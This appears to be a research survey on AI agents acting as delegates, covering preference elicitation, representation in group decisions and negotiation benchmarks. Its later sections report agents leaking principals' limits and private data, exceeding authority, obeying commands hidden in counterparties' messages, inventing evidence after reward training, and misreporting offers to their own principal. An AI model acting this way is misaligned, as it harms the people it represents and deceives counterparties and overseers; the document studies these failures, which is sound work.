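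No agent led in every role and market, and the tournament exposed two weaknesses that one-on-one contests would have missed. An agent trained only in isolated negotiations beat all eight rival carriers when carriers were scarce. When shippers were scarce and it had to compete for customers, the share of negotiations in which it won business fell from 62% to 16%. A version trained against rivals kept this share above 91% but, as a shipper, earned less than every rival in two of the three markets. The researchers traced this to a mismatch between the data it received in training and in the tournament.

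They also entered nine language models, which lost clearly to the two strongest conventional agents in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. The models were small enough to run on one workstation, so the result is weak evidence about today's best models. One won business only 2.5% of the time because its replies took longer than the 90-second limit, which reflects the hardware more than its bargaining skill.

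The people who run these tournaments assign the agents' goals, however varied the agents are. The MIT organisers decided how many points each term of a lease was worth to the tenant, and the freight researchers drew their prices from a formula. A delegate could therefore win every round and still be a poor choice for Ben if it assumed he cared most about price when he was more worried about the brakes.

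## Experiments on teaching an agent what its person wants

Outside a tournament, a delegate isn't given a table of what each outcome is worth to its principal, so it has to learn the principal's preferences. This is true even under the revelation principle, where the delegate only has to report those preferences honestly.

### Why preferences are hard to state

One obstacle, familiar from combinatorial auctions, is the number of possible bundles. Twenty items can form 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 bundles, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would need about four months of nonstop work.

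Markets therefore restrict what people can report. Business schools such as Wharton and Columbia assign courses with a system called Course Match. *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (2022) explains that students give each course a base value from 0 to 100 and can add an adjustment from −200 to 200 for any pair of courses. For 20 courses, that is 20 values and up to 190 adjustments. A student can report that two courses overlap, but she can't directly report that she wants Fridays free.

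People also tend to stop ranking before they finish. In *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025) asked 781 online workers to rank 50 paid tasks that appeared in random order. Fully sorting such a list takes about 39 moves on average, but the submitted rankings were only about 19 moves from the starting order. Most people moved their favourites to the top and left the middle as it was. Teams of MBA students did much the same when they ranked 31 company projects, although the ranking determined what they would work on all semester.

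People sometimes have no preference to report yet. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater and asked them about ten features, such as price, neckline and material. They could answer, ask to see examples, or ask for a technical explanation. Everyone needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People then stated a preference in 85% of cases after asking for examples and 75% after asking for an explanation. The researchers counted any written answer as a preference, so it is unclear how many people would have kept theirs when actually buying a sweater.

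### Asking only what the outcome depends on

Economists and computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models. Their methods mostly use two kinds of question. A person answers a value query by saying what a particular bundle is worth to them, and a demand query by saying which bundle they would take at given prices.

Suppose Ana is selling her bicycle, a lock and a helmet. Ben would pay $300 for the bicycle, or $340 for the bicycle and the lock. He has a helmet, and the lock is no use to him without the bicycle. Carla, who already has a bicycle, would pay $50 for the lock, $20 for the helmet and $70 for both. Three items form seven bundles, so a complete set of value queries would take 14 answers, seven from each buyer.

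An auctioneer could instead ask what each buyer would take if the bicycle cost $280, the lock $30 and the helmet $10. Ben would take the bicycle and the lock, and Carla would take the lock and the helmet, each for a gain of $30. Both want the lock, so the auctioneer raises its price to $45. Ben would now gain $20 from the bicycle alone but only $15 from the bicycle and lock together, so he drops the lock. Carla still wants both of her items, for a gain of $15. After four answers, each item has exactly one taker.

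This division of the items is worth $300 + $70 = $370, and no other division can be worth more. At the final prices, Ben could gain at most $20 and Carla at most $15 from any bundle, and the three items cost $335 in total. The total value of any division is the buyers' gains plus what they pay, so it can't exceed $20 + $15 + $335 = $370. The auctioneer never had to learn that Ben would pay $340 for the bicycle and the lock.

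Prices for single items don't always work, particularly when items are worth more together than apart. The auctioneer may then need a separate price for every bundle and every buyer. Sébastien Lahaie and David Parkes designed an auction with such prices in 2004. Each buyer's delegate keeps a list of bundles and their values, and gives any other bundle the value of the best listed bundle it contains. Ben's delegate needs only two entries, the bicycle at $300 and the bicycle with the lock at $340, to work out his values for all seven bundles.

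The auctioneer uses the lists to find the best allocation and set prices, then asks each buyer whether they are content. If Ben isn't, his delegate looks for a new entry. It might learn that all three items together are worth $340 to him, then ask about removing them one at a time. If the value stays at $340 without the helmet, the delegate leaves the helmet out of the entry. This method eventually finds the best allocation if people answer accurately, but they can tire of the questions before it does.

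### Language models as go-betweens

*Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) kept this auction and replaced the delegate. It measured how many exchanges each delegate needed with its principal before the auction reached 75% of the highest possible total value. The classical delegate needed about ten, as did a language model that chose which value and demand queries to ask. When the model guessed the values of bundles it had not asked about, it needed four. Adding one open question at the start about the person's tastes reduced this to two.

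Most of the saving therefore came from guessing. Guesses that are too high can make a person overpay, so the delegate cut each one by a quarter. A hybrid version switched to the classical method after ten rounds and gradually phased out its guesses, which let it start quickly and still reach the best allocation. The hybrid needed about ten more exchanges than the classical delegate to learn a person's values exactly. The guessing method also works through every possible bundle, of which there were only 64 in these six-item auctions, counting the empty one, but there would be over a million with 20 items.

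Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, applied a similar idea to assigning courses. A student fills in the Course Match form and writes a paragraph about what she wants, such as classes close together so that she gets an extra day off. A language model uses the paragraph to answer about 300 questions on which of two schedules she would prefer. A neural network then estimates how much she values different schedules from the form and the language model's answers.

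In simulations, students received schedules worth 19.3% more to them on average than schedules based on the form alone. An earlier method, in which students answer 20 of these questions themselves, raised the value by 14.2%. However, in 26% of the runs the student did worse with the language model's help.

The model chose the student's preferred schedule only about 72% of the time. Soumalias and colleagues proved that, with their training method, random errors need not distort what the network learns as long as the model is right more than half the time. In practice, the model had to be more accurate than that. When they simulated answers with a fixed error rate, the value of the schedules rose by 26.5% at 70% accuracy and by 4.3% at 60%, but fell by 14.2% at 55%. The simulated errors were independent, whereas a model that misread a student's attitude to morning classes would probably repeat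 the mistake in every question about them.

Much of the benefit seems to have come from correcting mistakes on the form. The simulator reproduced the errors students made in a laboratory study by Eric Budish and Judd Kessler. When the simulated students made about half as many errors, and much milder ones, the gain fell to 3.9%, which could have been due to chance. Every course had unlimited places, so the experiment tested how well the system learned preferences, not how well it would allocate scarce seats.

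Language models played the people in both experiments. Huang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to invent 27 bidders, describe their tastes and answer for them, and the same model ran the delegates. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash assigned similar values when it read the same descriptions, so the descriptions were clear, at least to language models. But the bidders were easy to describe because each consisted only of a paragraph of text. The simulated students started with exact numerical preferences, which a small model turned into prose. Real people may leave out what matters most, lose patience, change their minds or try to mislead the mechanism. The reduction in questions therefore only indicates what a delegate could achieve with a person who already knows what they want and describes it well.

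### Testing delegates against people's own choices

Rusak and colleagues did work with real people, who each wrote a short description of the tasks they liked and disliked before ranking the 50 tasks. A language model then estimated each task's utility to the person on a scale from 0 to 1. This utility was the probability *p* at which the person would be indifferent between having that task for certain and a gamble that gave them their favourite task with probability *p* and their least favourite otherwise.

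The researchers simulated markets of 50 people in which each task could go to only one person, and compared three procedures:

- In a random serial dictatorship, people take turns in random order, and each gets the highest remaining task on their own ranking.
- In a Hylland-Zeckhauser market, people spend equal budgets of artificial money on chances of getting the tasks. This procedure used the language model's utilities.
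- In the single-application game, each person applies for one task, and a random draw decides among those who chose the same one.

Two days later, 704 of the participants returned and chose among the tasks that the procedures had assigned them, without knowing which procedure had produced which task. When people in a market had different tastes, about 45% chose the task from the single-application game and about 35% chose the one from the serial dictatorship. When many people wanted the same tasks, the task from the Hylland-Zeckhauser market was more popular than it had been when tastes differed, but people chose the one from the serial dictatorship most often.

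According to the paper's abstract, participants preferred the model-based matches to simpler alternatives when competition was heavy. This is true in comparison with the single-application game, but not with the serial dictatorship, which used people's own unfinished rankings. Only the Hylland-Zeckhauser market used the model's utilities, so the experiment can't separate the effect of their quality from the effect of the procedure.

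*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. In the experiment, 267 people chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an agent, and then chose from 13 new pairs. Their bonus depended on a randomly drawn decision, either their own or an agent's, so everyone had a reason to write good instructions. The table shows how often agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the later choices.

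| What the agent knew about the person | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's first 13 choices | 73% |
| The person's first 13 choices | 74% |

Just two well-selected choices worked as well as the written instructions. Instructions that Claude derived from the choices did almost as well as the choices themselves, so the problem seems to be how people describe what they want, not the use of text. But past choices may be less useful outside lotteries, which have only prizes and probabilities. A bicycle has many features, and Ben may have bought only one before.

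Knowing the person improved the predictions by at most nine percentage points, because many people make similar choices. Teaching the agent through choices worked better for 46% of participants and teaching it through instructions worked better for 28%, with ties for the rest. When participants had to pick one of the two agents, 56% of those without a tie picked the one that worked better for them, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

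People are inconsistent, so a delegate can't be expected to match their every choice. Researchers who build digital twins, models that imitate a particular person, often compare a twin's accuracy with how often people repeat their own earlier answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes twins that predicted 71.7% of answers, or about 88% of this human benchmark, which implies that people repeated their own answers about 82% of the time. But the same twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects that researchers looked for, so a twin with a high average score can still differ in important ways from the person it imitates.

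### Standing in for people in group decisions

In a vote or a public debate, a delegate has to represent someone's opinions, for which there may be no price or later purchase to check against. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose judging representatives by outcomes. A representative need not use the person's words, provided that the group's decision is equally good for the people involved. In simplified form, their measure of unfaithfulness is

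max over τ of | E[*g*(ω) | people, τ] − E[*g*(ω) | representatives, τ] |

where τ is a mechanism for reaching a decision, ω is the decision, *g*(ω) is how much people value it, and E is the average over chance. The measure takes the mechanism for which the gap is largest.

Jarrett and colleagues tried this with records of 2,290 people in the United Kingdom who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, a language model drafted a statement that the group might agree on, everyone criticised the draft, and the model revised it. The researchers trained other models to write the criticisms and left the rest of the process unchanged.

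Models, not the participants, judged the results. One predicted how much the participants would agree with the final statement, and another compared the new statements with the originals. Predicted agreement fell little or not at all with the trained representatives. But the mediating model tended to ignore unusual criticisms, which makes the test easier to pass, because replacing an ignored dissenter with someone bland barely changes the outcome. In one example, a participant warned that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad. The smaller trained model replaced this warning with praise for how well the draft captured the issue's nuances, while the larger one kept it. Jarrett and colleagues intend their representatives for simulations and do not advocate using them in place of people in real decisions.

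*Generative Social Choice* (2023) aims to cover a group's range of opinion with a set of statements instead of a single one. With 100 people and five statements, each statement should appeal strongly to 20 people. In one test, each trial drew 80 of 100 participants at random, and a language model wrote a statement for a cluster of ten with similar views. Each statement's score was the 20th-highest rating it received among the 80. Across 50 draws, a single attempt came close to the maximum score about half the time, but some attempts were poor, so the method makes several and keeps the best. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) describes a later system that instructs the model to express "a single, clear stance" and not to list several viewpoints. This makes the statements more definite but leaves out disagreements within each cluster.

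The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, has proposed a more ambitious representative agent that would learn a person's preferences, goals and values and oversee other agents acting for that person. It suggests a "Volitional Turing Test", which an agent would pass if people couldn't tell its decisions from their own. The less demanding tests that CIP has described so far only check whether a model can predict the answers of demographic groups, using surveys of thousands of people in 70 countries. A model could predict these answers perfectly and still misrepresent a young woman who disagrees with most other young women in her country.

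### When a delegate blurs or changes its principal's views

Several experiments suggest that language models lose some of the differences between people. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studied a public website where agents debate on behalf of their users. An agent can write an opinion from its stored notes about the user or interview the user about the topic first. Pairs of opinions in a debate had an average similarity of 0.745 when agents worked from notes and 0.649 after interviews, where 1 means the same content. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same four words. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, though, and users who completed an interview may have had more distinctive views to begin with.

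Groups of agents can also misrepresent how people disagree. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compared human groups with agents that started from the same beliefs and found that the agents agreed too much. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) repeated a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on the Shin-Kori nuclear reactors with simulated participants. It found that a simulated debate can look like real deliberation without matching the population's opinions.

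People may not notice such errors in their own delegate. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, helped 12 people in the UK create agents to represent them on household energy. Each participant corrected a description of themselves, then tested and refined their agent. Ten of them strongly agreed that it represented them well. Fell then gave the people and their agents new questions to answer separately, with mixed results. The agents never chose a neutral answer, although some people did. One question was about slowing electric-car charging when renewable power was scarce. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on it, the agent was in favour. People worried about needing the car in a hurry, while the agents focused on the electricity grid. Each participant saw only their own agent, so none of them could see that the agents all leaned the same way.

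The objection is stronger if an agent can change the preference it is supposed to report. One participant wanted a discounted energy tariff for poorer households to apply only at certain times, so that people wouldn't watch television all day. The agent's answer mentioned how hard it can be for households to change when they use power. The participant came to agree and concluded that the agent had captured their view very well. The agent may have helped this person work out what they really thought, or it may have talked them into a different view, and either could produce a high agreement score.

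*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that asking about a preference always helps form it, and notes that even the order of questions can change people's answers. If so, no delegate can be perfectly neutral. A human shop assistant also influences what Ben wants, but a language model used by millions of people could push them all in the same direction.

Asking more questions is not enough when a person doesn't know what to look for. Saracay and colleagues tested shopping agents on simulated customers who had to learn about some features before they could form a preference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the customer's full preferences, but after a conversation of up to five turns, the customer ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time. Sometimes the agent recommended the right item but had not taught the customer enough to recognise it. Examples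 and explanations would help, but they would also give the agent more influence over what the customer comes to want.

Showing people what the agent has inferred lets them correct it. Fell's participants often toned down flattering descriptions, for instance by changing "open to new experience" to "moderately" open. But corrections can overshoot. After one participant opposed a discounted tariff, Fell updated the agent's description, and the agent then opposed a new proposal that included such a tariff, even though the participant was neutral about the proposal.

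The last safeguard is to let people correct what a delegate does in their name. Habermolt's users can edit their agent's notes, opinions and votes at any time, and a weekly email points out an action that may have misrepresented them. Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions, only eight revised one. Low and colleagues can't tell whether those eight were correcting the agent or had changed their minds. Correcting the notes affects only future debates, so the more an agent has already posted, the more its user has to find and fix by hand.

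## Bargaining tests: whether language-model agents serve and protect their principal

A delegate can know exactly what its principal wants and still bargain badly. Suppose Ben's delegate mentions that he would pay up to $300 for the bicycle, and then buys it for $298. Ana would have accepted $200, so Ben gets only $2 of the $100 surplus.

A test that only counted completed deals would record this as a success. To judge the delegate, researchers also have to measure its share of the surplus, whether it bargained competently or was lucky, whether it kept its principal's secrets, and whether it stayed within its mandate. They mostly do this in simulations, where they assign both sides' preferences, so they know what each possible deal is worth.

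### Deals that close on bad terms

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, released in May 2026, gives language-model agents two kinds of task. In the calendar task, an agent answers a meeting request from someone else's agent. In the marketplace task, it buys a single product from a seller's agent. The two sides' interests are directly opposed in both tasks, because the other person least wants the times the user most prefers, and any reduction in price comes out of the seller's earnings. The other side always opens with a time that clashes with the user's calendar or a price above the user's limit, so the agent has to negotiate.

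Outcome optimality is the share of the available value that the agent wins for its user. For a purchase, it is

(buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

so Ben's delegate would score (300 − 298)/(300 − 200) = 0.02. If Ana's delegate had opened at $340, Ben might think he had won a 12% discount, but the score would be the same. For a meeting, the user's favourite among the times when both people are free scores 1, and the least favourite scores 0. If those times are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 to the user, the middle one scores (0.5 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2), or 0.43.

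An agent that accepts any offer can still get a good result if the other side happens to make a good one. Microsoft therefore also measures due diligence, by comparing each of the agent's decisions with what a simple reference procedure would have done. The procedure checks the relevant information before acting, opens with a position that favours the user, and concedes only once better options have run out. An agent that matches the procedure on three of five decisions scores 0.6.

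The four models tested, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, completed nearly all their tasks. In the marketplace, however, every model's outcome scores were at or near zero, meaning that buyers paid almost as much as they were willing to pay. Judging by the due diligence scores, the models did poorly for different reasons. GPT-4.1 neither bargained sensibly nor got a good price in 95% of its purchases. The other three bargained diligently but still got a poor price in roughly 90% of theirs.

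Better instructions helped somewhat. When Microsoft told the agents to consult every available source and push for the best possible outcome, GPT-5.4's outcome score rose by 0.21 in the calendar task and 0.12 in the marketplace. No other model gained as much, and GPT-4.1's scores barely changed.

The agents did better on the calendar tasks. Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.5 on both measures in 90% of them. Microsoft also reports that calendar outcomes averaged below 0.5, and the two figures are hard to reconcile unless they come from different prompts or different groups of models. All four models faced Gemini 3 Flash as the opponent, so their results are comparable, but the tests don't show how they would do against other opponents. All four now have successors.

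Agents also miss gains that require no concession from either side. *Mind or Message?* (2026) describes 160 negotiations over several issues, including one on which both sides wanted the same outcome. The agents reached a deal 96.2% of the time, in about six turns, but they missed the shared preference in 76.6% of the deals. The average deal lost 20.5% of the joint value available. Choosing at random among the packages acceptable to both sides would have lost only about four percentage points more. Asking the agents to be honest or strategic about what they disclosed made little difference, so deception was not the main problem.

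### Turning a delegate's duties into checks

A delegate should not exceed its authority or reveal a medical secret, even to get a good price. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) takes five legal duties of people who act for others and turns each into a check that a program can run on a negotiation record.

In one scenario, an agent acts for Ethan, who has received a hospital bill for $5,450. It may settle for $2,650 or less on its own, must ask him before agreeing to more, and may never go above $3,600. It must also ask before sending his pay slips, and must not mention his recent inheritance. The agent's notes contain the inheritance, his medication and part of his Social Security number. Its documents include an itemised bill that charges twice for the same scan, and a hospital policy that offers a 55% reduction to patients who can document a low enough income. A careful agent would point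 out the double charge and ask Ethan whether it may send the pay slips.

Liu pairs each of 252 such situations, including refunds, rent, salaries and used goods, with seven kinds of counterparty, for a total of 1,764 scenarios. One kind is cooperative. The others make very low offers, stonewall, ask for private information under a pretext, invent a deadline, invent a rule that limits what they can pay, or hide commands to the agent in their messages.

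The counterparty follows a script, so every agent faces the same opponent. Each time the agent rejects an offer or makes a counter-offer, the counterparty concedes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to its limit. That limit moves in the agent's favor if the agent produces relevant evidence or asks for a supervisor. If the agent reveals its principal's limit, the counterparty offers exactly that amount and stays there. The principal is also a program, which answers requests for permission and, in 30% of situations, tightens the mandate partway through. In 10% of the scenarios no acceptable deal exists, and the agent should walk away.

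Liu tested 17 models whose weights anyone can download. The table shows how often they failed in each way.

| Duty | Failure | Lowest and highest rates among the models |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Agreeing to terms worse than the principal's limit | 1% and 26% |
| Authority | Accepting terms or sharing a protected document without the required permission | 2% and 23% |
| Confidentiality | Telling the counterparty the principal's limit | 2% and 80% |
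| Confidentiality | Revealing a sensitive fact or document | 3% and 33% |
| Candour | Asking the principal to approve an amount the counterparty has not offered | 0% and 27% |
| Diligence | Not asking for a supervisor when an institution stonewalls | 25% and 93% |

The main score, faithful success, requires the right outcome and no breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. It ranged from 6% to 75%. Of the 13,755 agreements the models reached, 48% involved at least one breach. Models that closed more deals also tended to have more faithful successes, so the deal rate is a fair guide to which model is better, but it can't show whether a particular deal was sound.

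Sixteen of the models revealed their principal's limit more often than they broke it. In one negotiation, an internet company offered a $140 credit. The agent asked for $165 but added that its client would complain to the regulator unless she got at least $145. The company agreed to $145. The agent had followed its instructions, but it had also revealed the lowest credit its client would accept.

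The hidden commands lowered faithful success more than any other tactic, by 12 percentage points on average compared with a cooperative counterparty. Agents obeyed them in 5% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. Stonewalling lowered faithful success by nine points and very low offers by seven, while invented deadlines and rules made almost no difference.

Liu tried several remedies on one model, Qwen3.5-9B, whose faithful success rate was 30%. A checklist of duties to consult before each step did not change that rate. Stricter loyalty instructions reduced breaches, but the agent became so guarded that its deal rate fell from 59% to 26% and its faithful success rate to 23%. Ordinary code that blocked unauthorised agreements removed nearly all of them, but did not affect what the agent revealed in its messages. The code is probably the most useful remedy for someone building a delegate,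 because it enforces the financial limits whatever the model decides.

Liu tested models small enough to run on a single machine, with step-by-step reasoning switched off or set low in those that support it. The failure rates are therefore weak evidence about the best current systems. But the tasks were feasible. A simple program with hand-written rules achieved 92%, although its author knew how the scenarios were built.

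### What a revealed limit costs

The same hand-written program shows the price of a disclosure. Liu measures surplus as

(*v* − *r*) / (*v*\* − *r*)

where *v* is the value of the deal, *r* the principal's limit and *v*\* the best deal that a faithful agent could have reached. If Ethan's agent could have got the bill down to $2,600, a settlement of $2,900 would score (3,600 − 2,900)/(3,600 − 2,600) = 0.7. The program averaged 0.70. When Liu added a single sentence that told the counterparty the limit, and changed nothing else, its surplus fell to zero.

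The script guarantees this result because it makes the counterparty take full advantage of any limit it learns. Liu notes that real language models often fail to do this, so the experiment gives the worst case for an agent that states its limit outright. When Liu inserted the same sentence into two language models' messages, they lost about 0.3 in the negotiations where they still reached a deal and had not already revealed the limit. They had less to lose because they had been winning much less than the program.

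*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested what newer models do with such information. Two copies of the same model bargained over the price of one item, and the researchers varied what each copy knew about the other side. They scored each negotiation by the product of the two sides' gains, which Nash's bargaining solution maximises, scaled so that an even split scores 1 and a failed negotiation scores 0. A price of $290 for Ana's bicycle would score 0.36.

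In negotiations of up to six messages, the researchers compared agents that knew only whether a mutually beneficial price existed with agents that knew both sides' exact price limits. With the exact limits, GPT-6 Sol's average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83, while Grok 4.7's fell from 0.71 to 0.17, roughly what a 95–5 split would score. Claude Opus 5.5 used the information to divide the gains evenly. A principal whose limit leaks may therefore lose nearly all the gains or very little, depending on the other side's model, which the principal can seldom choose.

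Erdogan and colleagues also had agents trade two kinds of goods. GPT-6 Sol agents achieved 97.7% of the possible joint gains when they knew only which good the other side valued more, and 90.8% when they knew the exact values. With exact values, they also made more counter-offers that raised their own gain but reduced the total. Claude Sonnet 5 agents did better with exact values, improving from 72.1% to 85.6%. These late-2026 models can find good trades, at least in simple markets, so part of the remaining problem is how they use what they know about the other side. Since both agents ran on the same model, the experiment can't show how one would fare against a stronger rival.

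### Comparing agents with an equilibrium

An agent that wins a good share of the surplus may still have taken longer than necessary or failed to understand what the other side's offers revealed. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compared whole negotiations with the behaviour game theory predicts. A manufacturer and a retailer had to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Each unit cost $30 to make and sold for $60 in the shop, and unsold units were worthless. The retailer knew whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40, but the manufacturer did not.

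If the retailer expects to sell about 80 units, ordering 80 creates the most value. Demand varies, so average sales would be about 76 units, worth $4,561. Making all 80 costs $2,400, which leaves a surplus of about $2,161. A payment of $3,500 would give the manufacturer $1,100 and the retailer $1,061. But the retailer has a reason to claim that demand is low, because the manufacturer will then expect a lower payment.

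Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main comparison, where each model bargained with a copy of itself, agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and created 95.4% of the possible surplus. They took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium where each side updates its beliefs from the other's offers. Manufacturers that made the first offer proposed about 60 units on average, which is halfway between the two likely levels of demand and doesn't suit either. In equilibrium, they would instead make an offer designed to get the retailer to reveal which level it expects.

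The extra rounds matter only if delay reduces profits. Liang and Xu told the agents that profits would shrink with each round, by 10% for the most patient party and 60% for the least. At those rates, the agents kept 66.2% of the possible surplus, compared with 96.4% in the equilibrium. A round between software agents takes seconds, so few principals would lose this much in practice, and Liang and Xu treat the calculation as a stress test.

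The agents had instructions to reject any deal that would lose money, yet the weakest model from each company accepted one, or had its counterpart accept one, in 19.2% of negotiations. The rate was 0.6% for the mid-range models and zero for the best. Almost all the failures came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models that do not reason step by step before answering. This is a reason to expect that models would do better on Liu's limits with reasoning switched on. Reasoning would not necessarily get them better prices, since three of the models in Microsoft's test were reasoning at high settings and still paid nearly their users' full limits.

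The split of the surplus varied with the company that made the model. When copies of the same model bargained, the buyer received an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. When the companies' best models bargained against each other, Gemini 3 Pro won 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller, although it was among the most capable models. A principal therefore can't assume that the most capable model overall will get the best price.

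Instructions about patience also mattered. The researchers told both agents how patient each side was, and Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share to these instructions. However, all the factors in the analysis together explain only 15% of the total variation. When the actual cost of delay was 10% a round, sellers did best on average by stating their patience accurately, whichever model they used. With five of the nine models, buyers did better by claiming to be less patient than they were. This is a small version of the meta-game, except that only one principal changed the stated patience, and the other side knew and believed the claim, which a real counterparty might not.

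### Five calendars and no overall view

An agent that schedules meetings for someone often has to deal with several other parties at once. In *CalBench*, Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave each of five agents a private, mostly full calendar and asked them to arrange five three-person meetings, one after another. Moving an existing appointment carried a penalty of 1, 2 or 3 in half the tasks, and always 1 in the rest. The agents could exchange messages, but each participant then had to enter the meeting separately, and the meeting failed if they chose different times.

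The agents in this task cooperate, but each still has to protect its user from unnecessary disruption and avoid revealing the whole calendar. Zou and colleagues compared the disruption from the appointments each agent moved with the disruption under the best possible schedule. They also measured how unevenly any excess disruption fell on the five users.

The privacy measure uses the agents' estimates, collected after each round, of how likely it was that each slot in the others' calendars was taken. An agent with no information would answer 0.5. Leakage is the sum of |belief − 0.5| over all the slots, counting only changes toward the truth, so another agent that became correctly certain about four slots would add 2. This measure relies on the agents' own reports, and another model that independently checked their messages found more leakage.

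The seven models scheduled 77% to 84% of the meetings when appointments had different costs. GPT-5.4 Mini leaked relatively little (4.6 on this scale, compared with 15.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro), but it had the highest excess cost and the most uneven burdens. It mentioned its own costs or constraints in only 6.3% of its messages, compared with 29.2% for the other models, so the other agents could not tell which of its appointments had a high cost to move.

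Privacy and fairness did not always conflict. Llama 4 Maverick leaked the least information, had the lowest excess cost and spread burdens most evenly. However, it scheduled only 77% of the meetings, and the cost figures exclude failed meetings. No agent revealed the private reason for an appointment, such as a visit to a clinic. A scheduling delegate seems to need a way to say that an appointment is hard to move without saying why.

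Simple rules did this more reliably than conversation. In one procedure without a language model, everyone sends the organiser their cost for each slot, and the organiser picks the slot with the lowest cost. It scheduled every meeting with two messages per meeting, and its excess cost was lower than that of most of the models. But the organiser learns everyone's costs, and Zou and colleagues assume that participants report them honestly. A self-interested delegate could exaggerate its costs so that others had to move their appointments. By contrast, a procedure set to protect privacy leaked nothing but scheduled fewer than half the meetings.

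### Training a small model to bargain

Companies train most language models to be agreeable and forthcoming, which helps a user who wants information but can hurt one who is negotiating for a low price. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a method they call SocialRL to train a small, four-billion-parameter open model from Alibaba specifically to represent a principal.

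The model played many negotiations against other agents and was scored from 0 to 1 at the end of each on how good the outcome was for its principal. Training then made the choices that led to higher scores more likely. For the two games about a price, the model first learned from examples, because on its own it almost never tried a low opening offer and so could not discover that low offers worked. The table shows average scores in six games, with the small model trained separately on each.

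| Game | Before training | After training | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying in Microsoft's marketplace | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Haggling over a Craigslist listing | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Choosing a meeting time | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Agreeing on a job contract | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

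Before training, the model revealed the buyer's limit or budget in 62% of its opening messages in the marketplace, and its first offer averaged 96% of that limit. After training, it almost never revealed the limit, and its first offer averaged 36% of it. In one Craigslist negotiation, the seller asked $275 and the buyer hoped to pay $209. The untrained model opened at $209 and paid $275. The trained model offered $150, then $165, turned down $250, and bought the item for $190.

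The model also learned to invent evidence. It justified its offers by citing the prices of similar items, although the simulation gave it none. The score depended only on the final terms, so training didn't discourage this. A principal who doesn't want to deceive people would need a different score, or a check on candour like Liu's.

Bargaining skill carried over between similar games but not between all of them. Practice on Craigslist listings raised the marketplace score from 0.17 to 0.49, while practice on meeting times cut the Craigslist score from 0.32 to 0.17. A single model trained on all six games in a carefully chosen order averaged 0.627, about the same as GPT-4.1. In a separate experiment, Hua and colleagues found that a model's results were related to how well it predicted the other side's next move, but not to how well it guessed their preferences.

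These figures also cast doubt on Microsoft's earlier ones. On a measure defined the same way, GPT-4.1 scored near zero in the original marketplace and 0.80 in this version. Hua and colleagues, who also work at Microsoft, rebuilt the task in their own software and changed the opponents, and either change could explain the gap. A low score in such a test therefore depends on the model, its software and its opponent together, so a company choosing a delegate would have to test the combination it intends to use.

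### When the principal stays involved

In most of these tests, the agent receives a description of its principal's preferences and then bargains alone. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, compared this arrangement with one where the principal, played by another language model, answered the agent's questions, gave guidance and had to approve the final deal. The comparison covered seven games, eight models and 11,200 negotiations.

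A principal's presence on one side raised that side's payoff by 13.7% on average. The gains were largest in games where two parties split a fixed amount, so most of the gain came from the other side. Payoffs did not change significantly in the two games about dividing several kinds of goods, where both sides can gain by finding a good trade.

The agents also misbehaved toward the counterparty about twice as often, by making false or misleading statements, pressing it with invented deadlines or promising things outside the negotiation. In 14.3% of games they misled or pressured their own principal, for instance by reporting an offer of $52 when the real one was $48. This conduct was unrelated to how good the deal was. It persisted even when the principal only sent stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you", which did not improve the payoff. A language model flagged the misconduct, so the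 exact rates are uncertain. Still, the principal's approval is a weaker safeguard if the agent misreports what the principal is approving.

### Whether a good delegate should press for everything

Outcome optimality treats every dollar left to the other side as a loss. Microsoft acknowledges that this can be wrong, since an agent that insists on the user's favourite time for a meeting with a senior executive may damage a relationship worth more than the time slot. Ana may likewise prefer to sell her bicycle to a neighbour for $250 and stay on good terms. If her delegate sold it for $290, the delegate would score 0.9 by Microsoft's measure but only 0.36 by the one Erdogan and colleagues use, which rewards an even split.

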